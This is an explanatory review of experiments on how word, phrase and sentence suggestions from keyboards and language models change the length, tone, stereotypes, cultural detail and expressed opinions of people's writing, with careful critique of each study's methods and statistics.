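The test is partly circular because the same model supplied the suggestions and scored the captions. Once people accept words they would not otherwise have chosen, a higher predictability score follows almost automatically. But it was not certain that people would accept such words. If they had tapped only what they were about to type, the number of unpredictable words would have stayed the same. The circularity limits what the six-point rise means, since a different model or a human reader might judge the captions' predictability differently. The counts of total words, adjectives and colour words do not depend on the model.

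The experiment's setup probably enlarged the effect. The model had trained on captions for pictures of the same type, so it suited the task far better than a general phone keyboard would. Participants could correct a mistake only by deleting back to it, which made typing laborious and tapping suggestions more attractive. The software also encouraged anyone who ignored the suggestions in a practice round to try again, and 48 people got that message.

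The instructions encouraged people to be concise, because some participants in a trial run had thought the goal was to write long captions. Every condition had the same instructions, so they can't explain the differences between conditions, but they may have made people more willing to leave out words. The researchers also didn't score how informative each caption was, so the shorter captions weren't necessarily worse.

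Each person wrote only four captions with each keyboard, and nearly all were a single sentence. Arnold and colleagues expected similar results for other concrete descriptions, such as product reviews, but were less sure about persuasive writing or longer texts. They did not claim that commercial keyboards have an effect of this kind or size. The experiment gives good reason to believe that single-word suggestions can make short descriptions less detailed, but little basis for saying that an ordinary text message loses 5 percent of its words.

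### Words against phrases

Longer suggestions influence people more, even when the suggested words are the same. Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, in *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (2016), had 20 students each write four restaurant reviews of at least 70 words. The keyboard always showed three suggested words. For two of the reviews, it also showed the five words most likely to follow each suggestion, in small type underneath. With or without this preview, tapping the same button repeatedly inserted the phrase one word at a time, so the only difference was whether writers could see the rest of the phrase in advance.

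With phrase previews, suggestions supplied 45 percent of the words in a review, compared with 28 percent with single-word suggestions. Part of the gap arose because people shown phrases were less likely to type out a word the keyboard was already offering. But the content also changed, since the keyboard had offered 63 percent of the words in the phrase reviews at the moment the writer entered them, compared with 51 percent in the single-word reviews. Participants said that phrases gave them ideas about what to say, and some complained that the phrases were trite.

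The students did not write faster with phrase suggestions, averaging 20.0 words per minute against 20.9 with single words. They moved quickly through a phrase once they had started it, and 24 percent of their consecutive taps on suggestions came less than 0.3 seconds apart, too fast to consider each word. But they lost that time because they paused longer before and after each phrase. *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content* (Arnold, 2020), a doctoral dissertation that includes both experiments, reports a pause after a suggestion of 1.8 seconds with phrases and 1.3 seconds with single words.

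The phrase experiment was small and had no condition without suggestions. The researchers also dropped 19 of the 80 reviews because suggestions had supplied more than 95 percent of the text, which left 61 reviews by 16 people. Some of the students may have been playing with an unfamiliar feature, so the measured effects are probably too large, according to Arnold's dissertation. Because reviews had to be at least 70 words long, the experiment also provides little evidence about length.

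### Several phrases at once in email

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people, about 60 percent of them non-native English speakers, each write four emails on a computer, such as birthday wishes to a manager or a request for a job reference. Participants wrote one email without suggestions and the other three with pop-up lists of one, three and six phrases, each up to four words long. The phrases came from GPT-2, an early large language model that the researchers had trained further on business email.

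The emails did not get shorter. They averaged 44.0 words without suggestions, 44.6 with one suggested phrase, 48.0 with three and 47.2 with six, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Email length varied so much (standard deviation 19 words) that the experiment could easily have missed a 5 percent change in either direction. Still, the averages show no sign of the shortening found in the caption experiment.

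Suggestions supplied about a third of the words in emails written with one phrase on offer, and over 40 percent with three or six. Since the emails stayed about the same length, the accepted phrases must mostly have replaced words people would have typed. Four-word sequences from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common in birthday emails written with suggestions. Sequences containing "lovely", as in "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common in those written without suggestions. In emails confirming an interview, people writing unaided more often mentioned the phone call they had just had with the candidate. Those writing with suggestions more often closed with an offer to answer questions, which would fit almost any email.

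Non-native speakers used more of the suggested text than native speakers, about 21 words per email against 14, and seemed to benefit more from it. With one suggested phrase, they finished an email in 215 seconds on average, compared with 234 without suggestions, while native speakers took slightly longer, 148 seconds against 140. These small differences could be chance. Six phrases slowed people down significantly, to 247 seconds overall against 196 without suggestions, and Buschek and colleagues estimated that each extra phrase in the list added about 0.6 seconds to every selection. More predictable writing is not purely a loss for someone writing in a second language, because a stock phrase may be better English than what it replaces.

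### Does "shorter" survive with large language models?

Suggestions from a large language model may not make writing shorter. On a phone keyboard, one tap adds one word, and tapping "tennis" early can cut a phrase short. With a large language model, one press of Tab can add ten words or a whole sentence. The writer can then continue with almost no effort, because the model can always suggest more text.

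*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States each wrote four short texts, three about topics such as a favourite food and one email asking for leave. About half of them saw inline completions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. This group accepted only 12.3 percent of the suggestions, yet accepted text made up an average of 53 percent of each text by Indian participants and 42 percent by Americans. Suggestions can supply much of a text even when writers accept few of them, because the system makes so many and each one is long.

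With these completions, Indian participants finished a text in 180 seconds on average, compared with 278 unaided, and Americans in 161 seconds, compared with 232. The experiment can't show whether completions lengthen or shorten writing, because every text had to reach 50 words and a counter turned green when it did. All the groups wrote texts of similar length, probably because people stopped soon after the counter changed.

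*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) suggests that the effect of suggestions on length depends on the rest of the interface. With either of two interfaces designed to encourage length, participants who had suggestions wrote over 100 more words than those who didn't. With an ordinary interface, suggestions made no significant difference. Participants were writing prompts for an AI rather than writing to another person, and the two groups compared came from separate experiments. Still, the results show that suggestions don't always shorten what people write. The shortening in the caption experiment seems to result from its one-word suggestions and one-sentence task, and longer completions may well lengthen writing when the writer has no set stopping point.

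### Vocabulary and similarity between writers

In the caption and phrase experiments, researchers checked people's words against the model's suggestions. This wasn't done in the email and GPT-4o experiments, so their effects on predictability are harder to compare. Later researchers have mostly measured vocabulary and the similarity between different people's texts, and these two measures can give conflicting results.

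A common measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. In the GPT-4o experiment, completions raised this ratio for Indian participants and left it unchanged for Americans. But the ratio only measures repetition within a single text, so if a hundred people all accept the same varied sentence, each of their texts scores well even though the texts are alike.

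Researchers compare texts using a model that converts each one into a long list of numbers reflecting its meaning and wording. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. In the GPT-4o experiment, texts on the same topic were more alike when their writers had completions. The increase was small within each country, at 0.26 standard deviations for Indians and 0.33 for Americans. Similarity between Indian and American texts increased somewhat more, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54, partly because Indian participants' writing moved towards American norms.

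The experiment's significance tests overstate the certainty of these results. They count each pair of texts as a separate observation, so 60 Indian participants yield 3,624 data points, even though each text appears in dozens of pairs. The direction of the effect is plausible and consistent with the stock phrases in the email experiment, but the evidence comes from only 118 people.

A follow-up found mixed evidence that accepting suggestions makes people's writing more alike. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave similar GPT-4o completions to all 149 participants, most of whom first saw a chart of values attributed to the AI. In the group that saw no chart, 36 percent of the text came from completions and the average similarity was 0.53. In one group that saw the chart, both figures were lower, at 24 percent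 and 0.46. But two other groups also accepted less text on average than the no-chart group, and their similarity scores were higher, at 0.58 and 0.60. None of these three groups differed significantly from the no-chart group in vocabulary, measured by the type-token ratio.

So how similar people's writing will be depends on both how much suggested text they accept and what they type themselves. Suggestions can also influence what they type, as Bhat and colleagues found for the topics people cover.

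### Suggestions compared with whole drafts

Chatbot drafts have a larger effect than completions. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), essays written entirely by a model averaged 496 words, nearly twice as long as the essays people wrote from the same instructions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment where essays by people who relied heavily on AI formed a tight cluster, while unaided essays were spread widely. These results do not carry over to completions, because a person writing with completions still decides where to start and when to stop, and types a good part of the text.

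*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 47 participants each wrote one text with an AI suggestion and one without. Those who saw a fully formed answer moved towards the AI's wording and structure, while those who saw only a partial hint moved less. But the full answers and the hints came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) compared email replies that people wrote on phones without AI, with suggested sentences, or with a whole drafted reply. Suggested sentences made people's emails more alike, even though they built their replies a sentence at a time. Cosine similarity between emails was 0.09 higher than for unaided replies, about half the 0.17 increase with whole drafts. Participants did not edit 92 percent of the suggested sentences they accepted.

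## Do suggestions change the tone, stereotypes and cultural detail of a text?

The most likely words can also be biased towards a particular tone or culture. A model trained on mostly favourable reviews will tend to suggest praise, and one trained on far more American than Indian writing may suggest Christmas before Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. Whether this bias reaches the finished text depends a good deal on what the writer already has in mind.

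### Praise in restaurant reviews

Online reviews are mostly positive. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, report average ratings of 3.6 stars out of five for a set of Yelp restaurant reviews, 3.9 for TripAdvisor and 4.2 for Amazon. To offset this positive skew, they trained a phrase-prediction model on equal numbers of Yelp reviews at each star rating. They then stopped partway through reviews the model had not been trained on and asked crowdworkers to compare the phrase the system would have suggested with what the reviewer wrote next.

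The suggestions still leaned positive. At the start of a sentence, the crowdworkers judged the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. The leaning was weaker mid-sentence, and single-word suggestions had no clear leaning. The phrases may have leaned positive because even one-star reviews contain pleasant phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me", and some list a restaurant's good points before the complaints.

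The researchers tested whether such a leaning affects what people write by having 38 people each write four restaurant reviews on their own phones. Participants chose and rated the restaurants before they saw the keyboard, which previewed phrases as the keyboard in the 2016 experiment had. The researchers skewed the phrases towards praise for two of the reviews and away from it for the other two.

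The skew had to be slight because people in trial runs ignored phrases that seemed irrelevant. The system generated 400 candidate phrases at a time, and a classifier estimated how likely each was to come from a five-star or a one-star review. A more positive or more negative candidate could replace one of the three most probable phrases only if it was at least 36 percent as probable as the phrase it replaced.

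Three crowdworkers then rated the positive and negative content of each sentence separately, each on a scale from 0 to 2. Positive content averaged 1.22 in reviews written with the positive phrases and 0.98 in those written with the negative ones. That gap is about three quarters of the difference associated with one extra star. Negative content did not differ significantly, so people seem to have made their complaints either way but varied how much praise they gave.

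Nobody wrote without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the positive phrases added praise, the negative phrases removed it, or both. The "negative" phrases were still slightly positive on average, scoring 0.07 on an automatic scale from -1 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the positive ones. This may be why the negative phrases didn't produce more complaints. The positive phrases were not significantly more positive than those of the unmodified system, so an ordinary phrase keyboard trained on reviews might encourage about as much praise as the deliberately skewed one.

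Some participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment, since the researchers asked for reviews of above-average and below-average restaurants and then asked about the sentiment of the suggestions after each review. But the researchers presented the suggestions as time-saving "shortcuts", which should have reduced any pressure to agree with them. Participants also commented more favourably on the positive phrases than the negative ones. A company that adjusted its keyboard to suit users' preferences would therefore have little reason to remove the bias towards positive phrases.

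### Smart replies and the person who receives them

In a conversation, tone also affects the other person. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, using a chat program they built. In their first experiment, 219 pairs of Mechanical Turk workers had to agree on three ways the site could better handle unfairly rejected work. For each person separately, the researchers randomly chose whether the program would offer smart replies from Google's system. Nobody knew whether their partner had them.

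Smart replies made up 14.3 percent of the messages, and people who had them sent about 10 percent more messages per minute. Their messages were also slightly more positive, by 0.026 on a scale from -1 to 1. When the researchers excluded the smart replies, the difference fell to 0.019 and was no longer statistically significant. This drop is small, so this result alone is weak evidence that the more positive tone came only from the smart replies.

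The second experiment gives better evidence. Each of its 291 pairs received Google's smart replies, positive replies such as "I can't agree more", negative replies such as "No you are not", or no smart replies. Conversations with negative replies were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with positive replies or Google's. When the researchers excluded the suggestions people had tapped, almost no difference remained. Google's replies did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no smart replies, so the evidence that the commercial product made people's language warmer is mixed.

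Smart replies therefore seem to change tone mainly because people send them. Bhat and colleagues found that longer completions also influence what people write about when they type their own words. This may be because a smart reply is already a complete message, so a person who declines "I like it" has little to build on. A half-sentence about loneliness can still suggest a topic to someone who declines it.

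Smart replies also changed how people saw each other. In the first experiment, people whose partners used more smart replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. The messages they typed were also more positive, by about 0.02 on the same scale for every ten-percentage-point increase in the partner's use.

The researchers compared people whose partners had randomly received the smart reply feature with people whose partners had not, and scaled the difference by how much more the partners with the feature used it. Comparing heavy and light users could have been misleading, because friendly people might use smart replies more. The random assignment makes a causal effect plausible, although it can't separate the effect of a partner's warmer tone from that of quicker answers.

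The more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and more dominant they found the partner, and the less close they felt, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. Suspected and actual use were only weakly correlated (0.22), so some people probably judged their partner more harshly for replies the partner had typed without help.

The suspicion may not have caused the harsh judgement, since a partner's curtness may itself lead someone to suspect canned answers. But *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, concludes that people react badly to AI in personal messages largely because they think the sender has outsourced the effort. If so, smart replies help a sender's reputation only while the recipient doesn't suspect their use.

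### Gender in invented stories

Suggestions that go against a stereotype can change who appears in a story, but writers resist them. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) had 414 people use a phone keyboard to continue seven story openings, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Of them, 340 saw up to three suggested words at a time and 74 saw none. For each story written with suggestions, the researchers told a language model either to follow a stereotype or to go against it, for example by suggesting words that would make the doctor a man or a woman.

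A second language model then identified the characters' genders in the 2,865 finished stories. Human annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed with it. The table shows how many stereotypical characters people wrote for every anti-stereotypical one, in stories whose opening didn't specify the character's gender. In the wedding stories, a partner of the other sex counts as stereotypical.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
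|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Person marrying Joe | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Person marrying Sherry | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Anti-stereotypical suggestions significantly changed the stories in every case except Joe's wedding. But even when all the suggestions went against the stereotype, stereotypical characters remained more common. Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference. This doesn't show that they are harmless, because people who wrote unaided already created nearly 15 male presidents for every female one, which left little room for an increase. The group without suggestions was also small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

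In the writing logs, people were less likely to accept a word that would make the detective or the president a woman than one that would make the character a man. They also rejected a same-sex partner more often for Joe than for Sherry. When the model suggested a threatening president, only 8 of 162 stories had one. When it suggested a threatening woman, people still wrote more women presidents than they did unaided, but made them benevolent.

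This selective acceptance limits what a company can achieve by correcting the model. In the detective story, among partners whose gender was clear, about 13 percent were women when people had no suggestions, 9 percent when the model suggested men and 42 percent when it suggested women. Baumler and Daumé assumed that a mixture of suggestions would fall on a straight line between the last two figures:

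women's share = 8.9% + 33.3% × p

Here p is the proportion of stories in which the model suggests a woman. If it suggests men and women equally often, p is 0.5 and the expected share of women is about 25.5 percent, nearly double the unaided 13 percent but still about three men for every woman. In the United States, 26.3 percent of detectives were women in 2023, and to match that figure the model would have to suggest a woman in about 52 percent of stories. A filter that only removes gendered words, like Google's ban on pronouns, would presumably leave the share close to 13 percent.

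The calculation assumes that each writer sees suggestions of only one gender throughout a story. An ordinary keyboard might show "he" and "she" side by side, and Baumler and Daumé expect that "she" would then have less effect. Participants who said their close friends considered women more competent than men wrote more women detectives than other participants did when the model suggested them. The participants' own gender made no clear difference.

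The participants were continuing someone else's story about fictional characters. Someone texting a friend about a real appointment knows whether the doctor was a man or a woman, and a suggestion is unlikely to change that. It could still affect how the writer describes the doctor's manner, but the experiment's results were less consistent for traits such as confidence and likeability than for gender.

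### Indian and American writers

Cultural detail can disappear even when writers keep their chosen subject. In the experiment from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had participants write in English about food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and also write a leave email. GPT-4o completions appeared for 36 of the 60 Indians and 29 of the 58 Americans.

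The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers had not told it to favour American culture. It offered Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something that pointed to India.

Indian participants often kept typing instead of accepting these first suggestions, and none of them wrote about the first celebrity the system offered. Christmas was the subject of 5 of 36 essays written with completions and 3 of 24 written without, which is almost the same proportion. Three people chose sushi, all of them with completions. Indian public figures appeared in 44 percent of essays with completions and 54 percent of those without. These numbers are too small to show that the completions changed anyone's choice of subject.

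The descriptions seem to have changed more. One person writing unaided about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with completions, mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also family gatherings, new clothes and gifts, which would suit many holidays. An unaided essay on biryani, a spiced rice dish, named a regional style, nutmeg and lemon pickle, while one written with completions praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these examples from essays by different people, so the examples illustrate the change but don't measure it.

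Completions made Indian and American texts more alike. Cosine similarity can't show which group's writing had changed, so the researchers also compared each country's texts written with completions to the other country's unaided texts. Completions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing. The Indians' writing apparently changed more, but the difference is small for an experiment with 118 people.

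Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it can rise with text length, as Liu and Shu (2026) showed in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut the same Reddit comments to 10 words and to 150 words. With one widely used text-comparison model, average similarity was 0.45 for the short versions and 0.61 for the long ones, although the authors and topics were identical. That gap is much larger than the increase from 0.48 to 0.54 in the GPT-4o experiment, but length probably doesn't explain that increase, because the Indian and American texts were all of similar length.

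Agarwal and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell Indian texts from American ones. It was right 90.6 percent of the time for unaided texts and 83.5 percent for texts written with completions. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Labelling every email Indian would have been right 55 percent of the time, so with completions the classifier could barely tell the two groups apart. Because the email task was not about food or festivals, this drop suggests that style converged as well as subject matter. But each person wrote only one email, so the result rests on 53 unaided emails and 65 with completions.

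Better grammar probably isn't the whole explanation. The drop in errors detected by a grammar checker wasn't significant in the Indian participants' texts, and it was about the same size in both countries.

Suggestions saved Indians 35 percent of their time and Americans 30 percent, but the difference was not significant. The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans benefited more, because they wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted. That measure is unfair to people who accept many suggestions. It divides their whole writing speed, including the words they typed themselves, by the number of suggestions they accepted, so accepting more suggestions almost automatically lowers the score. Indians accepted 25 percent of suggestions in an average text and Americans 19 percent.

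A better argument that the completions suited Indians less well is that Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 percent of their texts, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. But the researchers tested this difference by resampling the same texts 100 times and treating each resample as new data, which makes a small gap look far more certain than it is.

An experiment with whole drafts suggests that AI doesn't always pull writing towards an American style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own language. Each wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft available and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft available. In both countries, emails shifted towards the style of the draft.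 Japanese participants shifted most with the direct draft, and Americans with the apologetic one.

Part of that pattern is expected, because someone who already apologises a lot can't move far towards an apologetic draft. The researchers also chose drafts that differed as much as possible in style, so everyday drafts would probably have smaller effects. Inline completions give writers more chances to steer than a finished draft does. Still, based on this result, the direction of any cultural shift probably depends on the model's defaults, and a system with Japanese defaults could change how Americans write.

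### When writers go along and when they resist

Writers in these experiments tended to keep what they already had in mind and follow the suggestions where they were undecided. The restaurant reviewers kept their complaints, but their praise varied with the suggestions. A reviewer usually knows before writing whether the soup was cold, but may not have decided how warmly to describe the waiter. Indian participants ignored suggestions of the wrong celebrity, yet some described their own festivals in general terms.

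The detective stories show that a suggestion also has to fit the writer's expectations. The writers weren't describing a real detective, so no facts ruled out a woman, but they still rejected suggested female detectives more often than male ones. Similarly, Arnold concluded in the 2020 dissertation that people took on the sentiment of suggestions only when they seemed relevant. Several of Arnold's pilot studies with less conventional suggestions failed because writers considered the suggestions irrelevant.

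A suggestion that fits perfectly may change nothing, because the person would have written the same thing anyway. This is probably why stereotypical suggestions had little measurable effect. Biased suggestions should change a text most when the writer finds them plausible but would have written something different alone. Mild extra praise and a stock description of a family holiday both meet these conditions.

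People also find it harder to notice a slant in suggestions when they agree with it. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) describes people writing film reviews with suggested phrases that were skewed towards praise or criticism. Those whose opinion of the film matched the skew mostly did not notice it. One person writing a harsh review noticed it and complained, "Even if I was putting in negative views, it was coming out positively".

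The length of the suggestions may account for some of the differences between the experiments. The story writers saw single words, while the restaurant reviewers saw phrases and the Indian and American participants saw up to ten words. Baumler and Daumé offer this as one possible reason why their story writers held to stereotypes, when opinionated assistants with longer suggestions have moved people both for and against social media. They also suggest that stereotypes may be harder to shift than opinions. If length is the reason, phone keyboards that start to offer whole phrases will influence stereotypes more than the single-word keyboard in their experiment did.

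## Can suggestions change the opinions people express and hold?

A keyboard that suggests praise can make a restaurant review more positive without changing what the reviewer thinks of the food. When someone writes about a political question, suggested arguments might also change the writer's mind. Researchers have tested this with an opinionated assistant, a writing assistant set to favour one side of an issue. They measure the opinion in the text separately from the opinion the writer reports afterwards, because people can write things they don't believe.

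### The social media experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people in the United States write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. They chose this topic because people have mixed views on it and are willing to weigh both sides. They randomly assigned 508 participants to write with an assistant that favoured social media, 491 with one that criticised it, and 507 without suggestions.

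The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, a suggestion began to appear in grey, letter by letter, and grew to two sentences or more. Participants could accept it one word at a time with the Tab key.

The researchers placed a hidden prompt before the participant's text, instructing the model to explain why social media was good, or bad, for society. In trials, the model's continuations still followed any participant who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86 percent of the complete sentences suggested by the model supported the intended side, compared with 62 percent of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the participant had started.

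A separate group of 500 people labelled each of the participants' sentences as arguing that social media is good for society, bad for society, both or neither. Those who labelled the same sentence agreed 84 percent of the time.

The assistant had a large effect on what people wrote. In the group without suggestions, 28 percent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 percent that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds, not percentages. If they are odds ratios, the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28 to about 44 percent, and the critical assistant raised the share of critical ones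 from 38 to about 55 percent. On a scale from -1 to 1, the average post moved 0.29 towards the assistant's side, or half a standard deviation.

Convenience explains some of this effect. The researchers paid $1.50 for the task, so participants had a reason to finish quickly. Posts written in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while those that took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. But participants typed 63 percent of their sentences without accepting a suggestion, wrote about 25 percent jointly with the model and accepted only 11.5 percent whole. Bhat and colleagues later found in the same experiment's logs that the suggestions also influenced which topics people covered in their own words.

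The suggestions also shifted participants' attitudes, but less than their posts. After the writing task, participants answered the survey question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of those who had written unaided, 35 percent said it was good and 33 percent said it was not. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45 percent said it was good. The favourable assistant moved answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half of the effect on the posts. Anyone judging participants' views by their posts would therefore have overestimated how far those views had moved.

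The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Random assignment still makes the three groups comparable, so the average differences between them are good evidence that the assistants had an effect. But the experiment can't show which individuals changed their minds. At the end, the researchers also asked participants to recall what they had thought beforehand, and even those recollections differed slightly depending on which assistant they had used.

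### Whether the participants noticed

The researchers used these recollections to separate participants who had probably agreed with their assistant from those who had probably disagreed. Only 10 percent of those who agreed said its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable". Among those who disagreed, 30 percent said this, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Participants also thought highly of the assistant's knowledge, and only 15 percent of those whose views it contradicted said it lacked expertise.

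Few participants thought the assistant had influenced them. About 34 percent of those who agreed with it said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20 percent of those who disagreed. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in influence, since participants who disagreed accepted fewer suggestions.

The survey's phrase "balanced and reasonable" combines two judgements, so a participant who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no good way to answer. The results therefore probably overstate how many people failed to notice the slant. It is harder to dismiss the finding that few participants reported any influence.

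### More issues, and opinions measured in advance

Several of the same researchers ran two further experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without completions. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to help hide the study's purpose.

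The survey used a five-point scale, on which 1 meant no, 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant yes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who saw the slanted completions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the AI's completions favored than people who wrote unaided. An average difference of half a point could mean that half the group moved one point, or that one person in eight moved from 1 to 5. The completions had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

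The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote, which filled the main gap in the 2023 study. Each person wrote about one of four issues, and those with an assistant saw completions from GPT-4. The suggestions were against the death penalty and against letting people convicted of serious crimes vote, and in favor of genetically modified crops and fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock. Some of these positions are liberal and some conservative, so the experiment tested persuasion in both political directions.

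In Science News' example, a participant typed "In my view," and the AI assistant suggested text arguing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The attitudes of people who wrote with such suggestions shifted from their earlier answers towards the suggested position, while those of people who wrote unaided did not change significantly.

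Even participants who started with extreme views shifted significantly, according to *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026), a report by the Brazilian news agency Folhapress. The researchers still expect weaker effects on opinions tied to a person's identity or morals. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between, so a fair test would compare these participants with people who started with equally extreme views and wrote unaided.

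Participants were again mostly unaware of the influence. Roughly three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most said it had not influenced their thinking or their arguments.

### Warnings and debriefing

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this was surprising because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

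Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor who worked on both studies, was blunter in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, saying that "nothing helped". That is probably a little too strong, because the experiment divided 1,097 people among four issues and several conditions and could have missed a modest reduction in the effect. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a general warning removes most of it.

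One likely reason is that a warning about misinformation leads people to look for false claims, and these suggestions may not have contained any. A fair essay on the death penalty might include the familiar argument about cruel and unusual punishment. The slant came from leaving out arguments for the other side, which a reader will not notice by checking each suggestion separately. A debriefing has a different weakness, because it comes after the person has written the essay. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to the biased suggestion to work.

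Research on other kinds of AI assistance gives similar results. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, recalls a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people's play in a guessing game. The researchers repeatedly told some players that the praise was unrelated to how they played. Those players still felt better about themselves and rated their own performance higher than players who received neutral feedback.

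In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on people who received a whole paragraph from an AI. Before editing it, some writers had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They were no more likely to edit the paragraph than writers who saw no warning, and they preferred it to their own about as often.

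### How writing might change an opinion

People who read the arguments in a static list changed their opinions less than people who saw them as suggested completions. This weakens the simplest explanation for the effect, which is that the suggestions contained arguments people had not considered. If information were all that mattered, the two groups' opinions should have changed about equally.

The comparison is imperfect because the people with completions may have paid more attention to the arguments. People can skim a list once and forget it, while completions keep appearing and fit the sentence a person is trying to write. Still, reading the information as a list of points does not seem to account for the whole shift.

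Jakesch and colleagues had already argued against a purely informational explanation. Posts in their experiment differed from the first sentence onwards, but they would have expected persuasive arguments to change people gradually. This evidence is weaker because what people wrote can't show when their attitudes changed. A participant could have accepted a favourable first sentence and come to agree with it later.

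Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three other possible explanations, all of which start with the suggestions leading people to write in a more biased way. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

**Cognitive dissonance** is the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their attitudes. Someone who dislikes standardised tests but has just written that they are an objective measure could reduce the discomfort by deciding that the tests aren't so bad. In the classic experiment, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own view and give some of them more choice over whether to write it. The theory predicts that those given more choice will change their attitudes more (Sleegers et al., 2024, *When replication fails*).

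When many laboratories repeated this experiment for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), people with a high degree of choice changed their opinions no more than people with little choice. David Vaidis, who led the work, said the results call into question whether such experiments provide robust evidence for dissonance, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

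But *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) reports that people who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay. This makes it more plausible that slanted writing can change a writer's opinion, though it also casts doubt on the best-known explanation.

**Self-perception** theory holds that people partly work out what they think by looking at what they have done. Someone with no firm view on fracking might notice that they have just written three sentences in its favour and conclude that they must support it. An experiment with a trick questionnaire shows that people can readily do this. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people for their moral opinions on paper, then secretly reversed two of their answers. Sixty-nine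 percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

Accepting a completion is a milder version of the same situation, since the words appear in the writer's own essay but came from the software. But the theory applies best to people without settled views, so it is less able to explain why people with extreme opinions also shifted.

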